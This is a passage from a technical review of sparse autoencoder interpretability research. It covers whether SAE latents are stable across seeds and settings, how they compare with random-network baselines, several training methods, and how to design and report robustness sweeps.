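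Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were thousands of times more common than others. The SAEs had the correct width and L0 and explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK SAEs recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Even at the correct width and L0, the lack of a latent for a rare feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature is absent from the activations.

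Even when every feature was equally common, BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK did recover all 50 features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, possibly because that model had twice as many dimensions as features, whereas here there were 32 features per dimension.

A better test of absence is to train a classifier on the activations using labelled examples. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present even if the SAE missed it. If it fails, the researcher can rule out only information that this kind of classifier could have detected.

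Latent counts depend most directly on the settings. Widening the dictionary turned one weekday latent into seven, and two crosscoders with the same width and target L0 gave 3,176 and 134 chat-only latents. To infer the number of features from the number of latents, a researcher would need to show that the count levels off as width grows and stays similar when L0 and the penalty change.

### Claims about the model's own units

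The claim that a latent is the unit the model uses is much stronger than the claim that it is useful. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* gives a reason to doubt that a decomposition must have found the right latents if it reproduces the model's behaviour with few of them.

The paper trains some SAEs on GPT-2 Small "end to end", which means inserting the SAE's output into the model and penalising changes in the next-token probabilities, without requiring the SAE to reconstruct the activation. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE and an end-to-end one damaged the model's predictions about equally, but the ordinary SAE used 69 active latents per token and the end-to-end SAE used only 28, so the end-to-end SAE was clearly more efficient when judged by the model's behaviour.

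But end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds learned quite different latents, unlike the ordinary SAEs. They also reproduced the activations of later layers poorly, so the model may have reached similar predictions by a different route. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers made the latents similar across seeds again, at an L0 of 37. Matching the model's output alone had left many dictionaries possible, which training a single end-to-end SAE would not have revealed.

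### Claims that two models differ

A claim that model A has a feature that model B lacks needs a seed baseline, just as a comparison of settings does. The brain-scan study by Ahmed and colleagues shows why. They trained the same type of segmentation model on each of four groups of scans, then trained one BatchTopK SAE per model. They counted shared latents using Paulo and Belrose's rule, with the threshold raised to 0.8, and called the rest dataset-specific.

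| Pair of models | Shared latents | Scans in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult and paediatric tumours | 58.9% | 1,251 and 99 |
| Adult and sub-Saharan African tumours | 43.2% | 1,251 and 60 |
| Adult tumours and healthy brains | 36.1% | 1,251 and 576 |
| Sub-Saharan African tumours and healthy brains | 19.2% | 60 and 576 |

Ahmed and colleagues do not report how many latents two SAEs share when both are trained on the same adult model, so the 58.9% in the first row can't show how much the adult and paediatric models differ. A full baseline would also retrain the segmentation model on the same scans.

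They attribute the low overlap for the African scans mainly to differences in scanners and image quality. Another possible cause is that the group has only 60 scans. In Ghosh and colleagues' language-model experiments, SAEs trained on less data matched a reference much less well.

Ahmed and colleagues report scores of 100% for "stability" and "agreement", but neither shows whether the results would hold for a newly trained SAE. The stability test repeats the matching on random subsets of the same dictionaries. The agreement score measures how often the encoder and decoder pairings coincide, and their method keeps only latents whose pairings coincide.

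To show that a feature is missing from model B, it is better to look for its direction in B's activations, as Minder and colleagues did with latent scaling, than to look for a match in B's dictionary. If the dictionary has no match, the claim that the feature is absent still rests on a single run.

### What an intervention establishes

A single run can support a claim about behaviour if an intervention tests it. If a researcher adds a direction to the activations at a given strength and the output changes, that is a fact about the direction, even if another seed would not have produced the same latent. Anyone can repeat the test without the SAE.

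Ahmed and colleagues used this kind of test on paediatric scans, where their adult-trained model marked far too much tissue as edema (swelling around a tumour). Lowering the edema latents raised the edema Dice score (overlap with the correct region) from 39.4% to 74.2%. In a separate test on adult scans, changing adult-specific latents strongly affected the model's performance, while changing random latents had little effect. This is good evidence that the effects depend on which latents one changes.

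It doesn't show that those latents are natural units. Let $g$ be the gradient of some output with respect to the activation. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of a direction $d$ changes the output by about

$$\varepsilon\, g \cdot d,$$

so every direction with the same dot product with $g$ has the same effect. If $g = (1, 0)$, the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ change the output equally, although their cosine similarity is −0.28. Measuring more outputs narrows the possibilities, but activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a typical test checks only a few outputs.

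Korznikov and colleagues tested the same point by experiment. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with one part tied to random values. In one version the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder directions did. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or more. They report these scores for the baselines and for ordinary SAEs:

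| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding labelled properties with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The causal editing benchmark tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model without disturbing others. The constrained SAEs did as well as the ordinary ones, so a good score doesn't show that training found the model's own units.

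Calling these SAEs "random" slightly overstates how constrained they were. Each version froze only one part, so an SAE with a fixed decoder could still learn when each latent should fire. In the soft-frozen version, up to 36% of a direction's squared length could be learned, which may be enough to carry a lot of information about a feature. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

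### Why a readable explanation is a weak check

Many papers offer a written explanation and its interpretability score as evidence for a latent. A high score shows that the latent follows a pattern people can describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high score also shows that the studied model learned something, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

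They trained TopK SAEs with $k=32$ on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained embeddings (the input vectors that represent each token), and others randomised those too. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

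A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, based on texts that activated the latent. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to predict whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Results were similar on Pythia-160M with other widths and with $k=16$, so the overlap doesn't depend on one SAE setting.

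A random network can produce such latents because the text already has sparse structure. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has different directions but the same sparse $z$. An SAE can then learn a latent for a single word, and a language model can explain that latent easily. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random networks with nonlinear layers can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more.

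Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. They claim only that average explanation scores can fail to show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

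In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 control, agreement between seeds distinguished the trained model from the random one, but explanation scores did not do so reliably.

The low agreement for the random model is slightly surprising, since latents for single words should be easy to find again. Each run may have selected or grouped tokens differently, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only about 16,000 latents.

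A high explanation score is some evidence that a latent is stable across runs. In the trained GPT-2, perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. But in one SAE, 1,020 latents that recurred in fewer than 5% of the other runs had explanations scoring above 0.7.

### Trying many settings and reporting one

A sweep can mislead as badly as a single run if the researcher reports only the setting that worked. Suppose someone trains SAEs at $m$ settings and looks in each for an effect that doesn't exist. If each test has a probability $p$ of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

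$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

Four widths and three values of L0 give $m = 12$ settings. If each setting independently has a $p = 0.05$ chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$. A paper that reported only the successful setting would appear to have a 5% risk of a false positive, when the real risk was 46%.

The tests are rarely independent, because all the SAEs are trained on the same model and often tested on the same data. The chance of at least one false positive is then usually lower than 46%. However the tests depend on each other, that chance is at least 5%, the chance for one setting, and at most 60%, the sum over all twelve. Requiring $p$ below $0.05/12 \approx 0.004$ at each setting keeps it at 5% or less, but readers can apply this correction only if they know how many settings the researcher tried.

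Searching through latents creates the same problem inside a single SAE. If none of 16,384 latents is related to some property, a test with a threshold of $p = 0.001$ will pick out about 16 on average. With 131,072 latents the number is about 131, so wider dictionaries produce more false discoveries unless the researcher uses a stricter threshold.

Selection can also exaggerate a real effect. In the brain-scan study, Ahmed and colleagues tried steering strengths from −100 to 100 and two ways of applying them. On paediatric scans, adding a constant to the edema latents gave the edema score of 74.2%, while rescaling them gave 52.3%. When they applied the paediatric-trained model to adult scans, adding a constant slightly lowered the average score over all tissue classes, while rescaling slightly raised it.

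The paper acknowledges that a hospital would have no correct answers to use in choosing the strength, and suggests using signals such as the model's uncertainty instead. If 74.2% was the best result of the sweep, performance on new scans would probably be lower. Choosing the strength on one set of scans and measuring the effect on another would show whether it is.

### What recent papers report

A reader can judge these risks only if a paper states the width, the L0 and the number of runs. Four of the papers above report these to different degrees.

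| Work | Width | L0 or $k$ | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 to 65,536 | 64 in the main experiment; 29 to 93 in a comparison of penalties | 96 in the main experiment |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 73,728 or 131,072, depending on the model | 80 to 320 | 1 in the main sweep; 3 at an L0 of 160 |
| Heap and colleagues | 64 times the activation size; 16 to 128 times in a check | 32; also 16 in the check | Several seeds in an additional check |
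| Ahmed and colleagues | 16 times the activation size; 8 and 32 times in a comparison | 32 | One SAE per group of scans |

All four papers give the width and L0. They differ most in the number of runs, though four papers are too few to represent the field. Korznikov and colleagues say exactly which results come from one seed. These include their explanation scores, even at the L0 where the other measures have three seeds. The number of runs matters most for Ahmed and colleagues, because they draw conclusions about which latents are missing from another model's dictionary.

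### Canonical units or useful tools

Many of these claims reflect a disagreement about what a decomposition is for. Some researchers hope to find the unique, complete and indivisible units that Leask and colleagues call canonical. They first hoped these units would be neurons or attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and later that a wide enough SAE would find them.

Researchers still have good reasons to look for natural parts in a network's computation. If such parts exist, describing the computation in terms of them would let researchers count features, compare models and say with confidence that something is absent. Leask and colleagues mention a transformer that was trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello but also represented the state of the board. Agreement between seeds also points to structure that the model learned in training, since this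 agreement nearly disappears when the model's weights are random.

SAEs' failure to find canonical units doesn't prove that none exist. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the six basic features exist by construction, even though a wide SAE loses them. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist and suggest exploring other ways to find them.

Their pragmatic alternative is to choose the width by the task. On this view, a dictionary is good if it helps someone correct an error or detect a harmful output, so two different dictionaries can both be good. Researchers can then make progress without first settling what the true features are.

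The pragmatic view still requires a comparison with something simpler. If an SAE with partly random directions performs a task as well as a fully trained one, as in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, then learning those directions contributed little to the result. Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on another.

The two positions conflict less when the claim is specific. Measuring a steering effect doesn't require canonical units. Claiming that a feature is absent requires a complete dictionary or a test outside the SAE, and counting features requires a complete dictionary that also doesn't split, combine or duplicate them. For SAEs, the pragmatic view seems the safer default, because nobody has shown that any width or L0 gives a canonical dictionary of a language model. Under that view, claims about absence, counts and natural units need separate evidence.

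## Training methods that reduce dependence on one setting

Training SAEs at many settings and comparing them takes a lot of compute. Several groups have instead changed the training method so that the choice of width, L0 or seed matters less. Most of these changes bring a measurable gain, but some make runs agree in ways that reveal little about the studied model.

### Nested widths

Width is hard to choose because narrow dictionaries blend correlated features, while wide ones lose general latents to splitting and absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" because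 a new latent for that name fired instead.

Their Matryoshka SAE trains several widths inside one dictionary. The latents have a fixed order, and the first few must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. For nested widths $m_1 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux},$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents. The researcher either fixes the widths in advance or draws new ones for each batch.

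The earlier Detroit example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the latent for "US city" ($f_1$), and the outer level adds a latent for Detroit. If the city latent doesn't fire on Detroit, the outer level can still reconstruct $f_1 + f_2$ perfectly, but the inner level reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the city latent fires, the inner error falls to 1. An ordinary SAE has no inner level, so absorption doesn't raise its error.

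In a toy model with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, the Matryoshka SAE learned directions close to the true ones, while an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents absorbed the general features. Among SAEs with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAEs also had much less absorption and less overlap between latents. As width grew, their scores on tasks such as probing often held steady or improved, while those of other SAEs fell. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, and they took modestly longer to train.

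Chanin and colleagues point out that the narrow levels behave like narrow SAEs and so suffer from feature hedging. In the Detroit example, the inner level can lower its error further by mixing some of $f_2$ into the city latent.

Hedging adds specific features to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts them. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two effects cancel by weighting the levels differently. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. A weight of zero produced absorption, and a very large weight produced hedging.

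Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step from the widest level to the narrowest. With ten seeds per factor, a factor of about 0.75, which gives the narrowest level a weight of about 0.32, beat ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation. Higher factors did better on another benchmark, which tests whether removing latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue, and they could not fully explain why. They also show that one weight per level can't always balance every latent. The choice of width therefore matters less with this method, but researchers have to choose the levels and their weights.

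Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same latents recur across runs or sparsity levels, as Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method retrains the SAE in cycles. After each cycle, it scores latents by their contribution to the model's next-token predictions, freezes the encoder directions of the highest-scoring ones and carries them into the next cycle. According to Jedryszek and Crook, this produced a core of 197 latents, out of about 65,000, that persisted across cycles. Because the method itself carries the directions forward, their persistence shows that they remained useful, but not that training from a new seed would produce them.

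### Several sparsity levels, and ordered latents

HierarchicalTopK, which Balagansky and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies nesting to L0 instead of width. It trains one dictionary to reconstruct each activation at several values of $k$, so the few strongest active latents must give a usable reconstruction without the weaker ones. Researchers can then use the same dictionary at different sparsity levels without retraining.

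HierarchicalTopK also improved agreement between seeds in the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues. At an L0 of 64, 71.6% of its latents were stable and 2.8% were unstable, compared with 52.2% and 9.8% for TopK. Its explained variance was 0.876, compared with 0.892 for TopK. Lowering $k$ to 32 in an ordinary TopK SAE also increased stability, but it lowered explained variance more than HierarchicalTopK did and left more latents unstable.

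Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary that has to work at several values of $k$ has fewer equally good alternatives. That would explain the gain, but it doesn't mean the remaining dictionary is the right one. The range of $k$ still matters, because if some values are below the number of features present, their share of the loss should still reward mixed latents, as it does in a TopK SAE with $k$ too low.

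*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* uses a related idea to make separate runs agree. It orders the latents by training progressively longer prefixes of the latent list to reconstruct the activation. Gerasimov and colleagues say this makes latent indices less arbitrary and improves consistency.

Ordering the latents is probably most useful for breaking ties between equally good sets of latents. If the first latent must also do as well as possible alone, most of those sets become worse. Ordering also makes indices consistent, which is convenient but less important because matching algorithms can already handle shuffled latents.

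When features are correlated, the best direction for a single latent is a blend of them, as in feature hedging. Ordered runs could therefore all learn the same blend instead of an individual feature.

### Pooling latents from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a more stable dictionary from finished runs without changing the training objective. Their procedure has five steps:

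1. Train several SAEs at the same setting with different seeds.
2. Go through all their latents in turn, adding each to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a latent already there is at least 0.7.
3. Estimate how often each pooled latent reappears across the source runs.
4. Start a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that reappear most often.
5. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. A modest number of source runs produced most of the gain. When Gerasimov and colleagues instead chose the latents that reappeared least often, the SAE did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

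Benchmark scores changed little. The explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850 and probing accuracy from 0.656 to 0.673. The score for removing misleading cues fell slightly, and the score for targeted probe perturbation fell from 0.107 to 0.090, a difference much smaller than the noise Chanin measured in one version of the perturbation test.

For comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues reweighted the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs so that errors in directions where activations vary little counted for more. This could also reduce instability, but it substantially lowered explained variance. Pooling avoided that loss but required several complete training runs. They caution that the result does not show that a single run could be equally stable without worse reconstruction.

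Gadgil and colleagues proposed simple ensembling in 2025. The bagging version keeps all the latents of separately trained SAEs. Eight SAEs with 16,384 latents each and $k=64$ would give a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with up to 512 active at once and many near-duplicates. A latent that only one run found stays in the ensemble, whereas pooling probably discards it. Ensembling is therefore better for finding rare features, and pooling is better for a study that needs a compact dictionary of the usual size.

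Pooling can't correct an error that all its source runs share. If $k$ is too low and every run learns the same mixed latent, the new dictionary includes that latent. The selection is also noisy when there are few source runs.

### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook took a simpler approach and added a penalty on the squared weights of the encoder and decoder:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{enc} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{dec} \rVert^2\right).$$

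In their language-model experiments the decoder columns had length one, so the second term was constant and the penalty acted only on the encoder.

The experiments used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds and four values of $k$. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the fraction of live latents that were shared rose from under 2% to about 35%. The average highest cosine similarity rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

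Most of the dictionary's latents died in the process. Only 1,699 of the 16,384 were still alive at $k=40$, so the percentages before and after describe dictionaries of very different sizes. Under 2% of 16,384 is at most 327 shared latents, and 35% of 1,699 is about 595. The number of shared latents therefore rose, but by a much smaller factor than the percentage.

The starting point was also unusually low. Lim and colleagues reported an average best-match cosine of 0.79 for ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at $k=64$, though with half as many latents. The penalty may help much less where ordinary training already works well.

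Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly finds a suitable smaller width. If so, an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar latents, but they left that comparison for future work. The decoder similarity score that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to detect mixing partly supports this explanation. At $k=40$, this score was almost the same for live latents with and without the penalty (0.042 and 0.043), so agreement improved without clear evidence that the directions were cleaner. At larger $k$, however, the surviving latents overlapped less.

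Among latents with a valid explanation, the success rate of steering was also higher with the penalty, at 13.0% compared with 6.3% without it. But 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid explanation, and counting those as failures lowers its rate to 8.0%.

### Aligning encoder and decoder

Standard SAE training does not force a latent's encoder and decoder directions to agree. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, took the dot product of the two directions for each latent in ordinary SAEs and found two groups, one with high values and one with values near zero. Latents with higher values tended to have better explanations and were found again more often by a second SAE.

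Their method fixes the dot product at 1 for every latent. If $d_i$ is the decoder column and $a_i$ a freely trained row of numbers, the encoder row is

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i.$$

For example, if $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $a_i = (0.3, 0.5)$, the formula adds $0.7\,d_i$ and gives $e_i = (1, 0.5)$, whose dot product with $d_i$ is 1. Ignoring the constants, a latent now reads its own direction at the correct strength. Using one matrix for both encoder and decoder is a stricter constraint. It reduced dead latents in their tests but hurt reconstruction.

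Aligned training needs no extra coefficient. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, it improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and it cut the share of dead latents in ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents from roughly 20% to near zero. On Gemma, however, ordinary training was slightly better at removing misleading cues when L0 was 110 or lower.

Brzozowski and Chung measured agreement between seeds in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and $k=20$ on layer 12 of Gemma. The aligned runs were closer to each other than the unaligned runs throughout training, and the gap opened early and widened. They plot this result but give no number, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other methods. Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents. Also, $k=20$ is far below the L0 of roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for that layer, so the latents that match across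 runs may be mixed ones.

The constraint doesn't rule out absorption. In the absorbed solution to the Detroit example, the city latent has encoder $f_1 - f_2$ and decoder $f_1$, and the Detroit latent can have encoder $f_2$ and decoder $f_1 + f_2$, so the dot product of encoder and decoder is 1 for both latents.

### Archetypal SAEs and the shared start

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues) ties the dictionary to the data. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of representative activations, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. The representatives are 32,000 cluster centres from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If $C$ holds the centres and $W$ the weights, the dictionary is

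$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where the small correction $\Lambda$ lets directions move slightly outside the range of such averages.

On DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK, while explained variance was almost the same (89.3% and 89.5%). Fel and colleagues attribute the stability to the constraint.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the high agreement between runs to the starting point. In the published code, $W$ begins as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, and every run uses the same centres. All runs therefore start with the same decoder directions, $D = C$, while the TopK SAEs they are compared with start from different random directions. High agreement at the end may only mean that training did not move the runs far apart.

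To separate the two explanations, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions but no constraint. The distances below are one minus the average cosine similarity of one-to-one pairs, so lower values mean closer agreement.

| Training | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
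| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone gave closer agreement and better reconstruction than the full archetypal method. Switching off the constraint in the archetypal code gave the same numbers as the last row, but this is not extra evidence, because the two models are then mathematically identical.

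They also started archetypal runs from different random weights on Pythia-160M. The average distance from each latent to its nearest counterpart fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary TopK it fell to 0.17. So the archetypal runs converged, but more slowly. A poor starting point could be part of the reason, since random averages of thousands of centres may bunch near the middle of the data.

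Their second objection is that the cosine measure can be high because activations lie far from the origin, which makes all cluster centres point in roughly the same direction. For example, the points $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean they point in opposite directions. On DINOv2, the average cosine between centres was 0.298 before subtracting the mean and about zero afterwards. *Archetypal SAE* describes standardising the data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

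The objection to the shared start is convincing on the stability claim, because it is based on how the code works and the ablation supports it in both models. The claim that the constraint is useless for stability has weaker support. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that their tests cover only one class of images (rabbits), one layer of one language model and one set of training choices, and they also have a competing method. However, Gerasimov and colleagues independently found that archetypal SAEs reconstructed text activations poorly.

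Initializing a dictionary with k-means centres is also less arbitrary than using a random seed, because the centres come from the data. A fairer test would recompute the centres for each run from a different sample. If the final dictionaries still agreed, their agreement would be evidence about the activations.

Archetypal SAEs also have some evidence of correctness that does not depend on agreement. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether single latents could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for TopK and 76.8% for k-means alone. The test measures whether latents correspond to known objects, but it doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point.

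### Why agreement needs a separate check

All these methods narrow the set of dictionaries that training can reach or that the researcher keeps. This raises agreement between dictionaries whether or not the right one is still in the set. Mutual Feature Regularization (Marks et al., 2024) does this most directly, by training SAEs in parallel and rewarding similarity between them. Agreement between those SAEs mainly shows that training achieved that similarity. The best check for each method depends on which problems the method might hide.

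| Method | Error that agreement could hide | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs and ordered latents | Blended features in the early latents | Synthetic data with correlated features |
| HierarchicalTopK | Mixing caused by the lowest values of $k$ | Decoder similarity across different ranges of $k$ |
| Pooling | Errors common to all source runs; missing rare features | Source runs at other settings; labelled examples of rare properties |
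| Weight penalty | Features lost with the dead latents | An ordinary SAE with as many live latents |
| Aligned training | Absorption | A test for gaps in when general latents fire |
| Archetypal SAEs | Directions inherited from the shared start | New cluster centres for each run |

General benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these checks. Two SAEs with decoders frozen at the same random directions would agree perfectly, and Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly frozen SAEs show that both could still score well on these benchmarks.

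## How to design and report a robustness sweep

All of these training methods still require choosing settings, so a researcher who makes a claim from a decomposition has to check that the claim holds under other reasonable choices. The direct way to check is a sweep, a planned set of runs across several settings and seeds. Psychologists and statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for years, and much of their practice applies here.

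### Methods from other fields

Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, reanalysed a published psychology study of whether fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes differently depending on whether they are single. The original researchers had made several debatable choices in preparing their data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. Steegen and colleagues listed the reasonable options for each choice and used every consistent combination, which gave 120 versions of the data from the first experiment. The published analysis had found an effect on religiosity with $p = 0.012$, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a $p$ below 0.05.

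They call this a multiverse analysis. Besides counting significant results, they arranged all the $p$ values in a grid, with the choices along its edges. For social attitudes in the second experiment, 49% of 210 versions were significant. The grid showed a pattern that this percentage hides, which is that significance depended largely on how women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified. The result was almost always significant when they counted as single and almost never when they counted as being in a relationship.

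Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, would not have revealed this. It stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but they still see the results of only one combination of choices.

A specification curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues described in 2020, plots the same information, with the results in order of size and the choices that produced each one marked underneath. It is useful for a sweep with a hundred or more runs, but a small table is easier to read for a few dozen.

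Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2010 for choosing variables in a regression, is closer to the SAE case because it repeats a procedure whose result varies. It fits the regression to many random halves of the data at a range of penalty strengths, and keeps a variable if a large share of the fits at any one penalty select it. Counting how often a latent reappears carries over well to SAEs, but judging each latent by the sparsity setting where it reappears most often would hide differences between settings, because a latent that appears in every run at one L0 and hardly any at another would pass. The method's limit on false selections also assumes a fixed list of candidate variables, which SAE researchers don't have.

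Unlike rerunning a regression, retraining an SAE on the same data with a new seed gives a different result, so a sweep needs several runs at each setting. Latents also have to be matched between runs because, unlike regression variables, they don't have names that carry over. Researchers should therefore include the matching rule among the choices they fix in advance and report.

### State the claim and the pass rule

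"The model has a court-case latent" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which SAEs should contain the latent. A testable version is: "In BatchTopK SAEs on this layer, with 16,384 to 65,536 latents and an L0 from 20 to 180, nearly every run contains a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with this reference direction." The reference direction can come from an earlier exploratory run, but that run should not count towards the result, since a latent always matches itself.

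The pass rule specifies what "nearly every run" means. Requiring a match in all runs can reject stable latents. Suppose a sweep has 27 runs, and a latent has a 0.95 probability of reappearing at each setting, which is enough to meet Gerasimov and colleagues' definition of stable. The chance that all 27 runs contain it is $0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$, so about three in four such latents would fail.

With nine runs at each of three L0 levels, a more sensible rule is to require a match in at least eight of the nine runs at every level. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.95 then passes about 80% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.7 passes less than 1% of the time. Steegen and colleagues set no threshold for calling a result robust, and no single threshold suits every claim. A simple way to choose one is to calculate how often a good latent and a bad latent would pass.

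Other claims need different rules. A claim about the number of latents on a topic could require that the average count vary by no more than 20% between settings. A claim that one type of SAE scores better than another could require that the first type score better at every setting, by more than the usual difference between seeds.

Plascencia did this well in his synthetic experiments. Before training, he preregistered numerical definitions of recovering, merging and splitting a feature. He tested the code that applied them on awkward cases, including latents almost exactly at a threshold. No run recovered the full dictionary, and readers did not have to wonder whether he had changed the definition of recovery after seeing the results. He also reports that he ran only 10 of the 165 planned settings with the original training procedure, and he labels the faster procedure he used for the full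 grid as a departure from the plan.

### Choose the grid

A good starting rule for choosing the ranges is to include widths and L0 values that a competent researcher might have used alone. This adapts a standard from *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), which calls an option defensible if it could reasonably pass peer review as the only analysis in a paper.

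Two defensible options may measure different things, in which case a disagreement between them doesn't make either result fragile. Short and colleagues give the example of two common ways to score a perception test, by the proportion of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for bias in responding. The same can happen with width. SAEs with 16,000 and a million latents are both defensible, but the wider one may have a separate latent for each weekday. Before seeing the results, someone testing for a general weekday latent should either leave out the very wide SAE or write a rule that also accepts a group of latents.

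Published widths and L0 values span large ranges, so it makes sense to space the levels by a constant factor. L0 values of 20, 60 and 180 cover more of the range in use than 20, 30 and 40. At least three levels are needed to detect an effect that appears only in the middle or only at one end.

Combining every width with every L0 is better than varying them separately, because the best L0 can depend on the width, as it did in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model. Each combination should use several seeds. At a given width, using the same seeds for every L0 lets the compared runs start from the same weights.

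Four choices with three options each make a grid of 81 settings, or 243 runs with three seeds per setting. Short and colleagues describe tools that sample the combinations when there are too many to run. A researcher can do the same here, as long as they draw the sample before training.

Everything else should stay fixed, including the layer, the type of SAE, the training text, the learning rate and the auxiliary loss. This can be difficult because changing one thing often changes another. In Plascencia's experiments, making every pair of features nested instead of none also reduced the share of features active on an average input from 3.1% to 1.6%, because a feature that needs another to be present occurs less often. He acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity.

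SAE sweeps have at least two problems of this kind. With an L1 or JumpReLU penalty, the same coefficient can give different L0 values at different widths, so researchers have to tune it at each width or use BatchTopK. A wider SAE also needs more data to converge. Researchers can keep the number of training tokens fixed or increase it with width, but neither option is perfect, so they should report the number for every run. Ghosh and colleagues showed that good reconstruction doesn't prove that training was long enough.

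A researcher who also wants to claim that a latent would still appear if the training text were reshuffled or replaced has to vary that text as well as the initial weights.

### Separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the setting

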